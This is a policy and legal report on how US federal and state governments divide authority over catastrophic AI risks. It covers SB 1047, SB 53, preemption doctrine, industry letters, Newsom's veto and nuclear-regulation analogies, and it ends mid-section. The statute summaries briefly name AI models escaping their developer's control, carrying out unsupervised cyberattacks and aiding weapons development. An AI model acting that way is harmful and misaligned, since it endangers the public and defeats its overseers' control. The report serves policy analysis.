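# Federal and State Authority over Catastrophic AI Risks in the United States

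## Who regulates what, and which AI risks are at issue

The federal government and the states can both regulate companies that develop artificial intelligence. Since 2024 they have disagreed about who should deal with some of the technology's gravest risks, above all that an advanced AI model might help someone carry out a mass cyberattack or build a biological weapon. Most of the legal questions in this dispute are much older than AI. The legislatures of California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at such risks. Members of Congress have proposed federal rules, some of which would override state law. The White House has opposed state AI laws and taken its own security measures.

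### Frontier models and two kinds of misuse

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. To make one, a developer runs a program over a very large amount of text and other data and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the program predicts that data well. The developer then trains the model further to do useful work, such as answering questions or writing software.

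Lawmakers needed a definition of a frontier model that a company could check for itself, so they based it on the amount of computation used in training. SB 53, a California law from September 2025, defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, adaptable model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later rounds of training (AGORA archive of AI legislation, *California SB 53*, 2025). A processor doing a billion operations a second would need about three billion years to perform that many. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, New York, Illinois and a bipartisan draft bill in Congress use largely the same definition.

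The threshold of 10^26 operations is a proxy for a model's ability, and it has quickly become outdated. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. Better methods had achieved much of what used to require more computing. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. California's legislature anticipated some of this and required a state department to recommend updates to the definition every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and to follow any federal definition that fits the law's purposes.

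SB 53 also provides the working definition of a catastrophic risk. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a kind listed in the law. These include a model giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a model carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it; and a model escaping the control of its developer or user.

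In a cyberattack, the attacker looks for a flaw in software, writes code to exploit it, gets into a network, and moves through that network to the data or systems they want to steal or damage. Frontier models read and write software well enough to do much of this, and one person can run many copies at once, so attacks take less skill and time. Defenders can use the same ability to find flaws first and repair them, so a rule that removed the ability would also hurt defenders.

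Biological misuse requires both knowledge and physical work. Someone has to obtain a dangerous organism, grow it, keep it viable and spread it, and much of the difficulty lies in practical judgment that specialists acquire over years in a laboratory. A model could supply part of that judgment by explaining a method or working out why a step had failed, but it could not by itself supply the materials or do the physical work. California's definition focuses on the expertise that a model adds, since it excludes information that anyone could find in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model.

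The statute's weapons clause covers a model that helps a person, but its cyberattack clause covers only conduct without meaningful human oversight. An attack in which a hacker closely directs the model at every step would therefore seem to fall outside the cyberattack clause, however much damage it causes.

### Why both levels of government have a claim

States hold the police power, which is the general power to govern, including the power to protect public health, safety and welfare. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that the federal Constitution may restrict state governments but is not the source of their power. The Tenth Amendment reserves to the states or to the people all powers that the Constitution neither gives to the United States nor denies to the states (GPO, *Tenth Amendment*, 2012).

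Unlike the states, Congress has no general police power outside the capital and the federal territories, according to an EBSCO reference article, and must base every statute on a power the Constitution grants. For AI security, the obvious ones are defense, foreign affairs and interstate commerce. States have little authority in the first two; they may not, for instance, make treaties. The commerce power reaches furthest into ordinary business. In *United States v. Darby*, quoted in Justia's *Federal Police Power*, Chief Justice Harlan Stone wrote for a unanimous Court that Congress may use its commerce power even where the effect resembles a state's use of the police power.

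The same activity can fall under both federal and state authority. Suppose a company in San Francisco trains a model in data centers in several other states and sells access to it across the country. California can regulate the model as a danger to its residents, while Congress can regulate it as interstate commerce and, if the model could help a foreign power attack the electricity grid, as a matter of national defense.

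States and the federal government commonly regulate the same subjects. LSU Law Center's *The Police Power* lists food and drugs, the environment and workplace safety as examples, and adds that courts will usually enforce whichever law is stricter. They will not enforce a stricter state law if Congress has decided that federal law should override it.

### When federal law displaces state law

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law prevails over state law. This displacement of state law is called preemption. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service guide for legislators, explains the forms of preemption through Supreme Court cases.

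In **express preemption**, a federal statute or regulation explicitly displaces state law. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 forbids states to enact laws related to an airline's prices, routes or services, and the Supreme Court relied on it to stop a state from enforcing guidelines on fare advertising. Congress had largely deregulated domestic air travel and did not want the states to regulate it again. A preemption clause can thus remove state rules without replacing them with comparable federal rules.

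**Field preemption** can occur without a clause that expressly displaces state law. Federal regulation of a subject may be so complete, or the federal interest so dominant, that courts infer states may not regulate it. In 1941 the Supreme Court held that a federal system for registering foreign nationals displaced Pennsylvania's registration law. In such a field, federal law displaces even state rules that agree with it.

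**Conflict preemption** applies when nobody could obey both the state and federal laws, or when the state law obstructs a federal purpose. In the Court's hypothetical example of the first situation, federal law bans avocados with more than 7% oil and a state bans those with less than 8%, so no seller could comply with both. In 2000, the Court found the second kind of conflict in a Massachusetts law that limited state purchases from companies doing business with Burma. Congress had passed its own sanctions and let the president adjust them. Massachusetts had the same goal, but the Court found that its additional pressure upset the balance Congress had chosen and reduced the president's diplomatic leverage.

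The Burma case is the most similar of these to AI security, because a state might share the federal government's aim of keeping weapons knowledge from hostile groups and still obstruct its methods. But Congress had legislated in that case. Where Congress has passed no law on a subject, a state law has much less to conflict with, although the Constitution still limits the states in some other ways.

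In close cases, the outcome can depend heavily on how a judge describes the subject of a state law. The Supreme Court has often presumed that Congress does not mean to displace state health and safety laws unless that purpose is clear. It declined to apply this presumption in a 2000 case about shipping, which has a long history of federal regulation, but applied it to drug labels in 2009 despite a century of federal regulation there. Adkins and colleagues consider it unsettled whether the presumption applies in such fields. A state law on AI and biological weapons could plausibly be classed as either public safety or national security, and the classification could affect whether the presumption applies.

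Congress also decides how much room to leave states to regulate. It can set a federal floor, which is a minimum that states may exceed. The federal hazardous waste law, for example, has a clause letting states impose more stringent requirements. Congress can also set a ceiling, which stops states from going further than federal law. Some statutes, such as the Federal Meat Inspection Act for slaughterhouses, do this by forbidding state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones.

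Courts sometimes treat a federal standard as a ceiling, which blocks stricter state requirements, even when no clause in the statute makes it one. The Department of Transportation once let carmakers choose among several kinds of passive restraint, partly to lower costs and to let the public get used to airbags. In 2000 the Supreme Court held that an injured driver could not sue Honda under state law for leaving out a driver's airbag, because such suits would defeat the department's aim of giving carmakers a choice. In 2011 it allowed a similar suit over a seatbelt because giving carmakers that choice had not been an important federal aim. AI companies and state legislators therefore need to know both whether a federal standard exists and whether it is a floor or a ceiling.

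### Statutes, regulations, orders and guidance

Officials in Washington issue many documents about AI, and only some of them have the force of law over a private company.

A statute is a law passed by a legislature. The president or a governor normally signs it, though the legislature can override a veto. A regulation is a rule that an agency makes under authority from a statute. It binds companies much as a statute does, and a federal regulation can preempt state law, as the airbag rule did. An agency without that authority cannot make binding rules, however expert its staff, so the draft bill in Congress would empower the Secretary of Commerce to adopt rules under it.

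An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can have legal effects outside the government only to the extent that the Constitution or a statute gives the president that power. Such orders usually work by directing agencies to act, as President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws did. It set federal agencies several tasks to complete by March 11, 2026. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), only the Justice Department met the deadline, by setting up a task force to sue states. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026), thought it far from certain that this effort would succeed in court. A June 2026 order on frontier models invites developers to share their models with the government before release, but they can decline.

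Guidance is a published recommendation that nobody has to follow unless another law makes it binding. A state law can do this to federal guidance. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal guidance document on reporting safety incidents. A developer that chooses to follow the document then satisfies the state's reporting rule by meeting the document's requirements, and breaks state law by falling short of them.

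Proposals have even less legal force. In March 2026, the White House published a legislative framework that urged Congress to adopt national AI rules, but Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) advised companies that the framework did not change the law. The draft bill in Congress would bar states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models, but it does not displace any state law unless Congress enacts it.

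Much of the federal government's expertise in AI testing is at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. NIST is not a regulator and cannot license or fine AI developers.

### Three claims to test

Anthropic (2024) wrote to California's governor in August 2024 about a state bill on frontier models. One passage of the letter covers most of the issues in the later dispute, which is mainly about three questions.

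1. **Do these risks belong with the federal government?** Anthropic observed that they relate to national security and might in theory be best handled federally. That could be right for some tasks, such as testing a model against classified knowledge of weapons, and wrong for others, such as making a company publish a safety plan and keep to it.

2. **Will Congress act in time?** The company was concerned that it would not. It thought serious misuse might become possible in as little as one to three years, which puts the window between August 2025 and August 2027.

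3. **Can a state borrow federal expertise in the meantime?** Anthropic expected the AI Safety Institute, a unit of NIST, to produce non-binding guidance on national security risks that California could then use in its own regulations. For that to work, the institute has to publish something specific enough for a state to write into a rule.

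## California's SB 1047 and the letters of August 2024

Anthropic's letter was about Senate Bill 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced in February 2024. By August the bill was close to its final votes, and AI companies, business groups and California's members of Congress were writing to state officials about it. They disagreed about what the bill would do and whether a state should regulate these risks at all.

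### What the bill required

The text that both houses passed, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), applied to "covered models", whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. It also applied to companies that trained an existing covered model further, if the extra training was large enough and cost over $10 million. According to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*, Wiener's office said that a covered model would be substantially more powerful than any AI that existed at the time.

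SB 1047 aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included the use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that caused mass casualties, and a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill also covered casualties or damage on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it, as well as other harms of similar gravity. The cyberattack clause applied whether a model carried out the attack itself or gave a hacker precise instructions, so it was broader on this point than the clause California adopted a year later in SB 53.

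Under the bill, before training a covered model, a developer would have to protect it against theft, make sure it could be shut down, and write a safety and security protocol, which was a plan for testing whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm and for preventing such harm. The developer would have to publish the plan, with some redactions, and follow it. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would check each developer every year. Developers would have to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours. Companies that rented out very large computing clusters would have to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model.

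The Attorney General could sue developers who broke these rules. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a later violation. Even before anyone had been hurt, the Attorney General could ask a court to order a developer to comply.

Under the bill, California's Government Operations Agency would write rules for audits, issue safety guidance and update the computing threshold each year. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have to approve these measures before they took effect. The governor would appoint five members, including specialists in AI safety, in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

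Wiener changed the bill substantially on August 15. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that the amendments dropped a planned state body called the Frontier Model Division, removed a perjury penalty and changed the legal standard for developers. Earlier drafts had required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk, while the final text required "reasonable care" to avoid one. Anthropic, which had offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it, proposed several of the changes. The letters written before August 15 therefore concern a somewhat stricter bill than the ones written after.

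### Weapons expertise and scarce talent

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on August 21 to oppose the bill. It argued that the federal government was best placed to manage the risk of AI-assisted weapons because its agencies had the necessary technical and policy expertise. It listed the National Security Council, the White House science office, the defense and intelligence agencies, and the Commerce Department (including NIST and its AI Safety Institute). It said these bodies could also manage a crisis and its international aspects.

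This is clearly right for some tasks. Judging whether a model's answers would help someone build a weapon can require classified knowledge, which a state has no obvious way to get. But SB 1047 gave state officials few tasks of that kind. Developers would have done the testing, and private auditors would have checked their work. In court, the Attorney General's lawyers would have had to prove a lack of reasonable care, a familiar kind of claim. State officials would have needed weapons expertise mainly to write and approve the safety guidance, and the bill reserved a board seat for a weapons specialist and required the guidance to be consistent with federal guidance.

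Wiener answered on the same day. PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill* quotes him as saying that OpenAI had not criticized "a single provision of the bill" and had only argued for leaving the matter to Congress. That is a little unfair, since OpenAI did object to giving the Attorney General and the board responsibility for weapons risks, though not to the duties to test models and write safety plans. Wiener thought that a duty to test for catastrophic abilities could only help national security. His office's press release, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), named two supporters of the bill with long federal experience. John Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, had directed the Defense Department's AI center, and Andrew Weber had been the assistant secretary of defense for nuclear, chemical and biological defense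 programs. Both came from the part of government that OpenAI wanted in charge.

OpenAI preferred federal regulation to SB 1047, but the specific measures it endorsed were much weaker than regulation. It supported three bills in Congress that, by its description, would give congressional backing to the AI Safety Institute, widen access to AI research resources, and improve education about AI. It also pointed to the voluntary safety commitments that it and other companies made to the White House in July 2023. None of these measures would have required developers to follow a safety plan. The argument from expertise therefore supports a well-funded federal institute, and perhaps a federal regulator one day. But rejecting SB 1047 on that basis in 2024 meant leaving safety plans voluntary until Congress passed something stronger.

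OpenAI also argued that people who understand both AI and weapons are scarce, and that if states compete with the federal government for them, expertise will be spread more thinly and policy will be less effective and more fragmented. It did not estimate how many such people California would need.

The nearest available staffing figure comes from SB 53, the narrower law that followed. A California Legislature analysis of that bill reported that the state's Department of Justice expected to need eight staff positions, at about $2 million a year including outside consultants. The positions were for attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries, few of whom would otherwise be testing models for the federal government. SB 1047 would have needed more specialists because it had a board, audit rules and annual safety guidance, but one state would still have taken only a handful of experts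 away from federal work. The loss of experts becomes a more serious concern if many states each set up their own board. That would be a good reason to build up technical expertise in one place and let the states draw on it.

### A patchwork of laws and the threat to leave

In this debate, a patchwork means a set of differing state laws, and a company that sells the same model everywhere has to satisfy them all. OpenAI thought a single set of federal policies would encourage innovation and help the United States lead in setting global standards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's main business lobby, made a similar complaint to Governor Gavin Newsom the next day. It warned of a "potential new patchwork of regulations" and thought the bill would duplicate federal efforts.

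In August 2024, a patchwork of state AI laws was still a prediction, though a reasonable one, as New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier AI laws. But a veto in California could not stop other states from legislating. Only Congress could, by passing a law that preempted theirs. Sunny Gandhi made this point in *Setting the Record Straight* on behalf of Encode Justice, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 1047. He suggested that if members of Congress found state action inappropriate, they should write a federal law against the same risks and let it override California's.

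The patchwork argument is therefore a good one for a federal statute, and it gets stronger as more states act. It gives much less reason to block the first state, which by itself creates only one set of rules. A better version of the objection, which the companies did not spell out, is that California's market is so large that developers might follow its rules everywhere, in which case its legislature would in effect be deciding for the whole country. Someone who thinks national rules need national consent could object to that even if no other state passed a law.

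OpenAI was concerned that the bill would hurt competitiveness by slowing innovation and leading engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. It quoted a warning from Representative Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat from San Jose, that companies might incorporate elsewhere "or simply not release models in California". Wiener replied that moving would be pointless because the bill covered any company doing business in the state. He added that the technology industry had wrongly predicted the same thing about California's data privacy law.

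His answer addresses moving a headquarters better than withholding a product. Lofgren had an example of the latter, because Meta had just decided not to release some advanced models in Europe. Gandhi thought it would make no business sense to abandon what he called the world's fifth-largest economy over a modest compliance cost, but Meta had held models back from a larger market than California. However, a federal law with the same requirements would place the same burden on the same companies and extend it to every state. Competitiveness is therefore a reason to keep the rules light, whether they are state or federal, and only the cost of dealing with several different laws is a reason to prefer federal ones.

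### The federal interest

Eight California House Democrats wrote to Newsom on August 15, before the bill had passed, and asked him to veto it. The signers were Lofgren, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. They acknowledged that it was somewhat unusual for members of Congress to comment on a state bill. According to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*, they argued that methods for understanding AI risks were "still in their infancy" and that the bill focused on extreme scenarios and neglected deepfakes and misinformation. They also expected the bill to put California's economy at risk for very little gain in safety.

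Those objections concern the bill's content and would apply equally to a federal bill with the same provisions. Four days later Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the speaker of the State Assembly and dealt more directly with the division of power. Both had resisted federal preemption of California's privacy laws and of its special authority under the Clean Air Act. But they thought the federal interest was sometimes so substantial that state legislatures should defer to "the federal legislative efforts", and they considered SB 1047 such a case.

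One of their reasons was that a person planning a biological or chemical attack needs physical tools as well as information, so the country should concentrate on federal rules that control those tools. The need for physical tools does make biological weapons harder to build, and it is a good reason for federal rules on laboratory supplies and equipment. But it is not a reason for federal rules on AI models, and SB 1047 would not have interfered with rules on laboratory supplies and equipment. The argument also has little bearing on cyberattacks, since a hacker can do a great deal of damage with an ordinary computer.

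Lofgren and Eshoo also pointed out that a state cannot control the internet. If California restricted the release of modified models whose weights anyone can download, someone in another state could publish one and Californians could download it. The bill reduced this problem by putting its main duties on the company that had trained the original model, wherever that company was based, as long as it did business in California. It could not have done much about a developer with no connection to the state. A federal statute would reach every American developer but would face the same problem with foreign ones, so the two representatives noted that the federal government would have to negotiate international rules. No state can negotiate those rules, but California's law would not have prevented the federal government from doing so.

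Neither Lofgren and Eshoo nor OpenAI identified a federal rule on model safety that SB 1047 would have contradicted. Massachusetts lost the Burma case because Congress had already chosen its own approach. Congress had made no comparable choice on model safety, and California was being asked to defer to federal efforts that might not produce a law. Deferring could still be wise if a state law would make a good federal one harder to pass, or if a federal law was coming soon. The two representatives did not argue that a state law would have this effect, and they gave no date for a federal one.

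### Guidance "which does not yet exist"

Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, which handles AI legislation, had begun the exchange with a letter to Wiener on August 7 (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She mainly objected that the science of AI safety was too immature to support the bill. She wrote that the bill required companies to "adhere to" voluntary guidance from industry and NIST "which does not yet exist", and that it based legal liability on that guidance. Developers did not yet have standardized tests to determine with confidence whether a model could cause a critical harm.

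She was right about earlier drafts. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis of the bill, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), lists among a developer's duties that it "implement all covered guidance", which included NIST's publications and industry best practices. The California Legislature's draft of June 5 had the same requirement. A developer would have had to follow whatever NIST recommended, even though NIST intended its recommendations to be voluntary.

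The Assembly's privacy committee then proposed a broad restructuring of the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. By July 3, the California Legislature had removed the requirement, and in that day's draft it asked developers only to "consider applicable guidance" from NIST and other reputable standard-setting organizations. Lofgren's letter, sent five weeks later, described a requirement that was no longer in the bill.

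Wiener replied to her on August 11 that NIST had already published detailed draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models the month before. He also defended referring to such guidance in the bill, arguing that its requirements could develop along with the science as NIST and industry revised their standards. If legislators waited until the standards were completely clear, he said, they would never pass anything.

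The final text used federal material in more places than this exchange suggests:

| Section | Who had to act | What the bill required |
|---|---|---|
| 22603(i) | Developers | "Shall consider" applicable guidance from the AI Safety Institute and NIST, along with industry best practices and state guidance |
| 22604(b) | Operators of large computing clusters | Consider applicable guidance from the institute and NIST, along with industry best practices |
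| 11547.6(d) | The state agency, when it updated the computing thresholds | Take similar federal thresholds into account |
| 11547.6(e) | The state agency, when it wrote binding audit rules | Make the rules, "at a minimum, be consistent with" the institute's and NIST's guidance |
| 11547.6(f) | The state agency, when it issued safety guidance | Meet the same minimum of consistency |
| 22603(j) | Developers with federal contracts | Follow the state's safety duties except where these strictly conflicted with the contract |
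| 22609 | Everyone | Follow the bill except where federal law preempted it |

The duty to consider guidance would have required a developer to look at what the institute and NIST recommended, but not to follow it. If neither had published anything relevant, the developer would not have been in violation. Lofgren's objection therefore fails for both the version of the bill she was writing about and the version that reached Newsom.

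The clauses addressed to the state agency were stronger, and they came closest to Anthropic's suggestion that California could use federal guidance in its own regulations. If the institute had recommended that auditors have no financial ties to the companies they check, California's audit rules would have had to be consistent with that, and an auditor who deliberately broke the rules could have faced a civil penalty. Nonbinding federal advice would thus have gained legal force in California through a state regulation. The phrase "at a minimum" suggests that the state could require more than the institute recommended, as long as the two did not conflict.

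The bill required the agency to issue its audit rules and safety guidance by January 1, 2027, even if the institute published nothing. Without federal guidance, though, the agency would have had to rely on its own expertise, which would have given more weight to OpenAI's doubts about state expertise. Tying state rules to a federal body that California did not control was also risky, because the state's minimum would fall if the institute weakened or withdrew its guidance. The bill named the institute, which the Commerce Department renamed and gave a different focus in June 2025.

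The federal contract clause partly addressed the concern about national security. If the Defense Department had hired a company to build a model and the contract's terms strictly conflicted with California's requirements, the contract would have prevailed. But if the contract did not address a subject, such as shutdown procedures, there would have been no conflict, so the state's rule would still have applied. A developer that also sold the model to the public would have had to meet all of California's requirements for that use.

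Lofgren's broader point about the science is harder to dismiss, because the final bill still required developers to take reasonable care in testing for dangerous abilities when experts disagreed about which tests were any good. To judge whether a developer had been careful enough, a court would have considered how its safety plan compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. Until good federal standards existed, the practical standard would have been whatever the leading companies were doing. That might have been tolerable, since these companies knew the most about testing, but it would have let the industry set its own standard of care.

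However, the immaturity of the science does not favor the federal government over the states, because if nobody can yet test reliably for a dangerous ability, a federal statute cannot rely on such a test either. Lofgren's argument supports research followed by legislation, at either level. Anthropic accepted much of her premise. It described AI safety as a young field in which developers were still working out best practices through original research, so it opposed detailed rules. But it wanted companies to write their own safety plans, be honest about them and face liability if a poor plan led to a disaster, and these duties do not require a settled test.

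Lofgren also relied on one existing federal finding. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency, concluded that the government should monitor AI models with freely downloadable weights but not restrict access to them at that time. Lofgren thought SB 1047 would lead companies to stop releasing such models, because they could be liable for what other people did with them. Federal expertise did not always support stricter rules, but SB 1047 directed developers and state officials only to the AI Safety Institute and NIST and did not mention NTIA, whose conclusions were less favorable to the bill.

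### Whether to wait for Congress

In his reply to OpenAI, Wiener wrote, "I agree that ideally Congress would handle this," but added that Congress had not done so and that he doubted it would. Anthropic held almost the same view. Both supported federal action but, unlike OpenAI, also supported state action until it came.

Wiener based his doubts on Congress's record. He told Lofgren that, apart from the law against TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology legislation since computers used floppy disks. It had passed no law on data privacy, net neutrality or protecting people from the harms of social media, and California had legislated on all three itself. His office argued that if the state had applied OpenAI's reasoning to data privacy, Californians would have had no protection for their data.

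Lofgren and Eshoo credited the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which they had helped to write, with NIST's framework for managing AI risks and with federal programs to study them. The act shows that Congress could legislate on AI, but the results they listed were research and voluntary guidance. Those results do not contradict Wiener's claim if he meant laws that impose duties on technology companies, as his examples suggest. After Newsom's veto, Lofgren stated in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) that the issue belonged at the federal level and that Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance". Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, had called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" in August and referred to the work of a bipartisan House task force on AI, according to Longterm Wiki's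 copy of her statement. A task force can prepare a law, but a state official deciding whether to wait for one would want to know when it was likely to pass.

Anthropic's argument about timing bears most directly on that decision. Anthropic feared that serious misuse might be only one to three years away and that Congress would not act in that time. If so, waiting for a better federal law would mean having no such law during the period of greatest concern. If either judgment was wrong, the case for a state bill was weaker. Nobody on the other side of the correspondence offered a different timetable.

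Anthropic gave SB 1047 cautious support, telling Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that it was not certain of this. It worried most about enforcement before any harm had occurred. The state agency could set binding requirements for auditors, the auditors had to check whether a developer had taken "reasonable care", and the Attorney General could go to court over any part of the law. Anthropic feared that these provisions together might let state officials dictate how companies should make models safe.

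Anthropic's opposition to detailed rules is in tension with its suggestion about federal guidance. More specific advice from the AI Safety Institute would be more useful to California, but a state regulation based on it would also look more like the rules Anthropic opposed. Timing may partly resolve this, because Anthropic thought that prescriptive rules could become appropriate in as little as two or three years, once developers knew which practices worked. Until then, a state might do better to require companies to consider federal guidance and explain their choices than to turn the guidance into a list of obligations.

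### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed the bill on August 28 and the Senate gave final approval the next day. Newsom (2024) vetoed it on September 29 but rejected the claim that California had no role in regulating the national security implications of AI. He wrote that a California-only approach might well be justified, "especially absent federal action by Congress". He also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

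Newsom vetoed the bill because he disagreed with how it chose which models to regulate. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, but he thought smaller, specialized ones could prove just as dangerous, so the bill might give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not the setting was high-risk.

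Later developments support part of Newsom's argument. Some of the Claude models that advanced the state of the art in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The California agency could have changed that threshold from 2027 on. But the legislature had written the $100 million minimum into the bill itself, so a powerful model that cost less to train would generally have stayed outside the law unless the legislature amended it. Newsom's point about high-risk settings is less persuasive for catastrophic risks. A person who wants help with a biological weapon could use a general-purpose chatbot with weak safeguards and would not need a model that a hospital or a power company has deployed.

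In vetoing the bill, Newsom cited the AI Safety Institute's unfinished, evidence-based guidance on national security risks as an example of the work that should inform policymakers. Lofgren had used the absence of this guidance as a reason to put the bill aside, and Anthropic had expected it to supply material for state rules. Newsom insisted that any California approach rest on empirical evidence, but did not specify what evidence would be enough. His position on the division of power between the federal and state governments was close to Anthropic's, while his demand for more evidence resembled the House members'.

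According to Roll Call, Wiener responded that the companies now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", given Congress's "continuing paralysis" over technology regulation. In California, the veto led to an expert working group and then to SB 53, according to a 2025 California State Assembly committee analysis. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, also wrote to the House members who had asked for the veto, as MacKenzie reported in *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*. The group reminded them that they had praised some of the bill's provisions, such as its whistleblower protections, and asked them to lead in getting those provisions through Congress.

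## How nuclear, chemical and data security rules divide the work

Newsom's veto left open a state role in a field that involves national security. American states have had such roles for decades, even with materials that could kill many people. The rules for nuclear material, chemical plants and computer security each divide the work differently between the federal government and the states, but none excludes the states solely because of the danger.

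### California's halt on new nuclear plants

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own and run nuclear reactors under federal license. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now issues those licenses, and under the act only the federal government may regulate the radiation safety of reactors. A state that finds the federal standard too lax cannot require thicker containment walls.

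California nevertheless stopped companies from building new reactors. The U.S. Supreme Court considered two provisions of the state's law in *PG & E v. State Energy Comm'n* (1983). One required a state commission to find, plant by plant, that there would be enough interim storage for spent fuel. The other barred new plants until the commission found that the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of high-level waste permanently. No such method existed, and two utilities sued.

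The Court unanimously upheld the moratorium but declined to rule on the storage provision because the commission had not yet applied it to any plant. It agreed with the utilities that Congress had taken over the whole field of nuclear safety, so a moratorium adopted for safety reasons would have been invalid. But states had always decided whether they needed a new power plant and whether customers could afford it, and Congress had left them that power. California had offered an economic reason for its moratorium. Without permanent disposal, spent fuel could pile up until reactors had to shut down, leaving customers to pay for idle plants. The justices accepted this reason without investigating whether legislators had really been worried about radiation. LexPlug's *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation & Development* states that the act does not preempt state laws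 that set conditions on new plants for economic reasons.

A law journal article, *Pacific Gas and Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development*, warned that the ruling might let states interfere in areas of substantial federal interest. The worry is reasonable, because a state that dislikes nuclear power for any reason can usually find an economic argument against it, and the effect of blocking a reactor is the same whatever the motive.

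The case offers states only limited support on AI because California won by pointing to a purpose other than safety. SB 1047 openly aimed to prevent mass casualties, and a safety purpose like that would have invalidated the moratorium. If Congress ever took over AI safety as completely as it took over reactor safety, the state laws most directly concerned with catastrophic risk would be the most vulnerable to preemption, while state laws on fraud or consumer prices might survive. Congress has passed no such statute for AI, so a state can still give safety as its reason.

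### How states license radioactive material

Reactors account for a small share of nuclear licenses. Hospitals use radioactive material to treat cancer, construction firms use it to inspect welds, and universities use it in research. In 1959 Congress added section 274 to the Atomic Energy Act, which allows the NRC to hand over much of the regulation of these uses to states. States that accept are called agreement states. Kentucky became the first in 1962, according to the National Law Review's *Tennessee Establishes First-in-the-Nation State Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (2026).

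Indiana became the 41st agreement state in September 2026. WBAA's *Indiana will oversee some radioactive materials under new federal agreement* (2026) reports that the NRC administers about 10% of the country's more than 18,000 radioactive materials licenses, and agreement states handle the rest.

The text of section 274, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, draws the line partly by the kind and quantity of material and partly by the purpose of the rule. A state can take over material only in quantities too small to form a critical mass, which is the amount needed to sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Together with the Supreme Court's ruling, this produces the following division:

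| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Whether a reactor or uranium enrichment plant is safe to build and run | The NRC |
| Imports and exports of nuclear material | The NRC |
| Protecting nuclear secrets and guarding against the diversion of material usable in weapons | The federal government, even in an agreement state |
| Licensing hospitals, laboratories and industrial users | The state if it has an agreement, otherwise the NRC |
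| Whether a new power plant is needed and affordable | The state |

Federal and state regulators can therefore both have authority in the same state. *Connecticut signs agreement with NRC for handling of nuclear material* (Nuclear News, 2025) reports that Connecticut took over 104 licenses when it signed its agreement in 2025, while the NRC kept control of the two reactors at the Millstone power station. Although states do not control reactor licensing, the NRC must tell a state about an application to build a reactor there and let its representatives offer evidence and question witnesses.

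To get an agreement, a governor certifies that the state's program adequately protects public health, and the NRC checks this and decides whether the program is compatible with its own. NRC's *State of Indiana* (2026) describes how NRC staff reviewed Indiana's laws, staff qualifications, inspection schedule and licensing procedures against 28 criteria. They found several small mismatches between state and federal rules, which Indiana promised to correct, and judged the program adequate overall.

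After the handover, the NRC periodically reviews each state's program and can suspend or end the agreement, normally after giving the state notice and a chance for a hearing. In an emergency that the state has failed to contain, the NRC can act without a hearing, but only while the danger lasts and only as far as needed to deal with it.

### Whether agreement states can be stricter

Under this arrangement, a state gives up much of its freedom to depart from federal rules. The NRC sorts its rules into categories that determine how closely a state must match them. Indiana's *Regulatory Requirements Program Elements*, part of the state's application to the NRC, explains that state rules must be essentially identical to the federal ones when they set basic radiation standards or have significant effects across state borders. For some other rules, a state need only achieve the same essential objectives.

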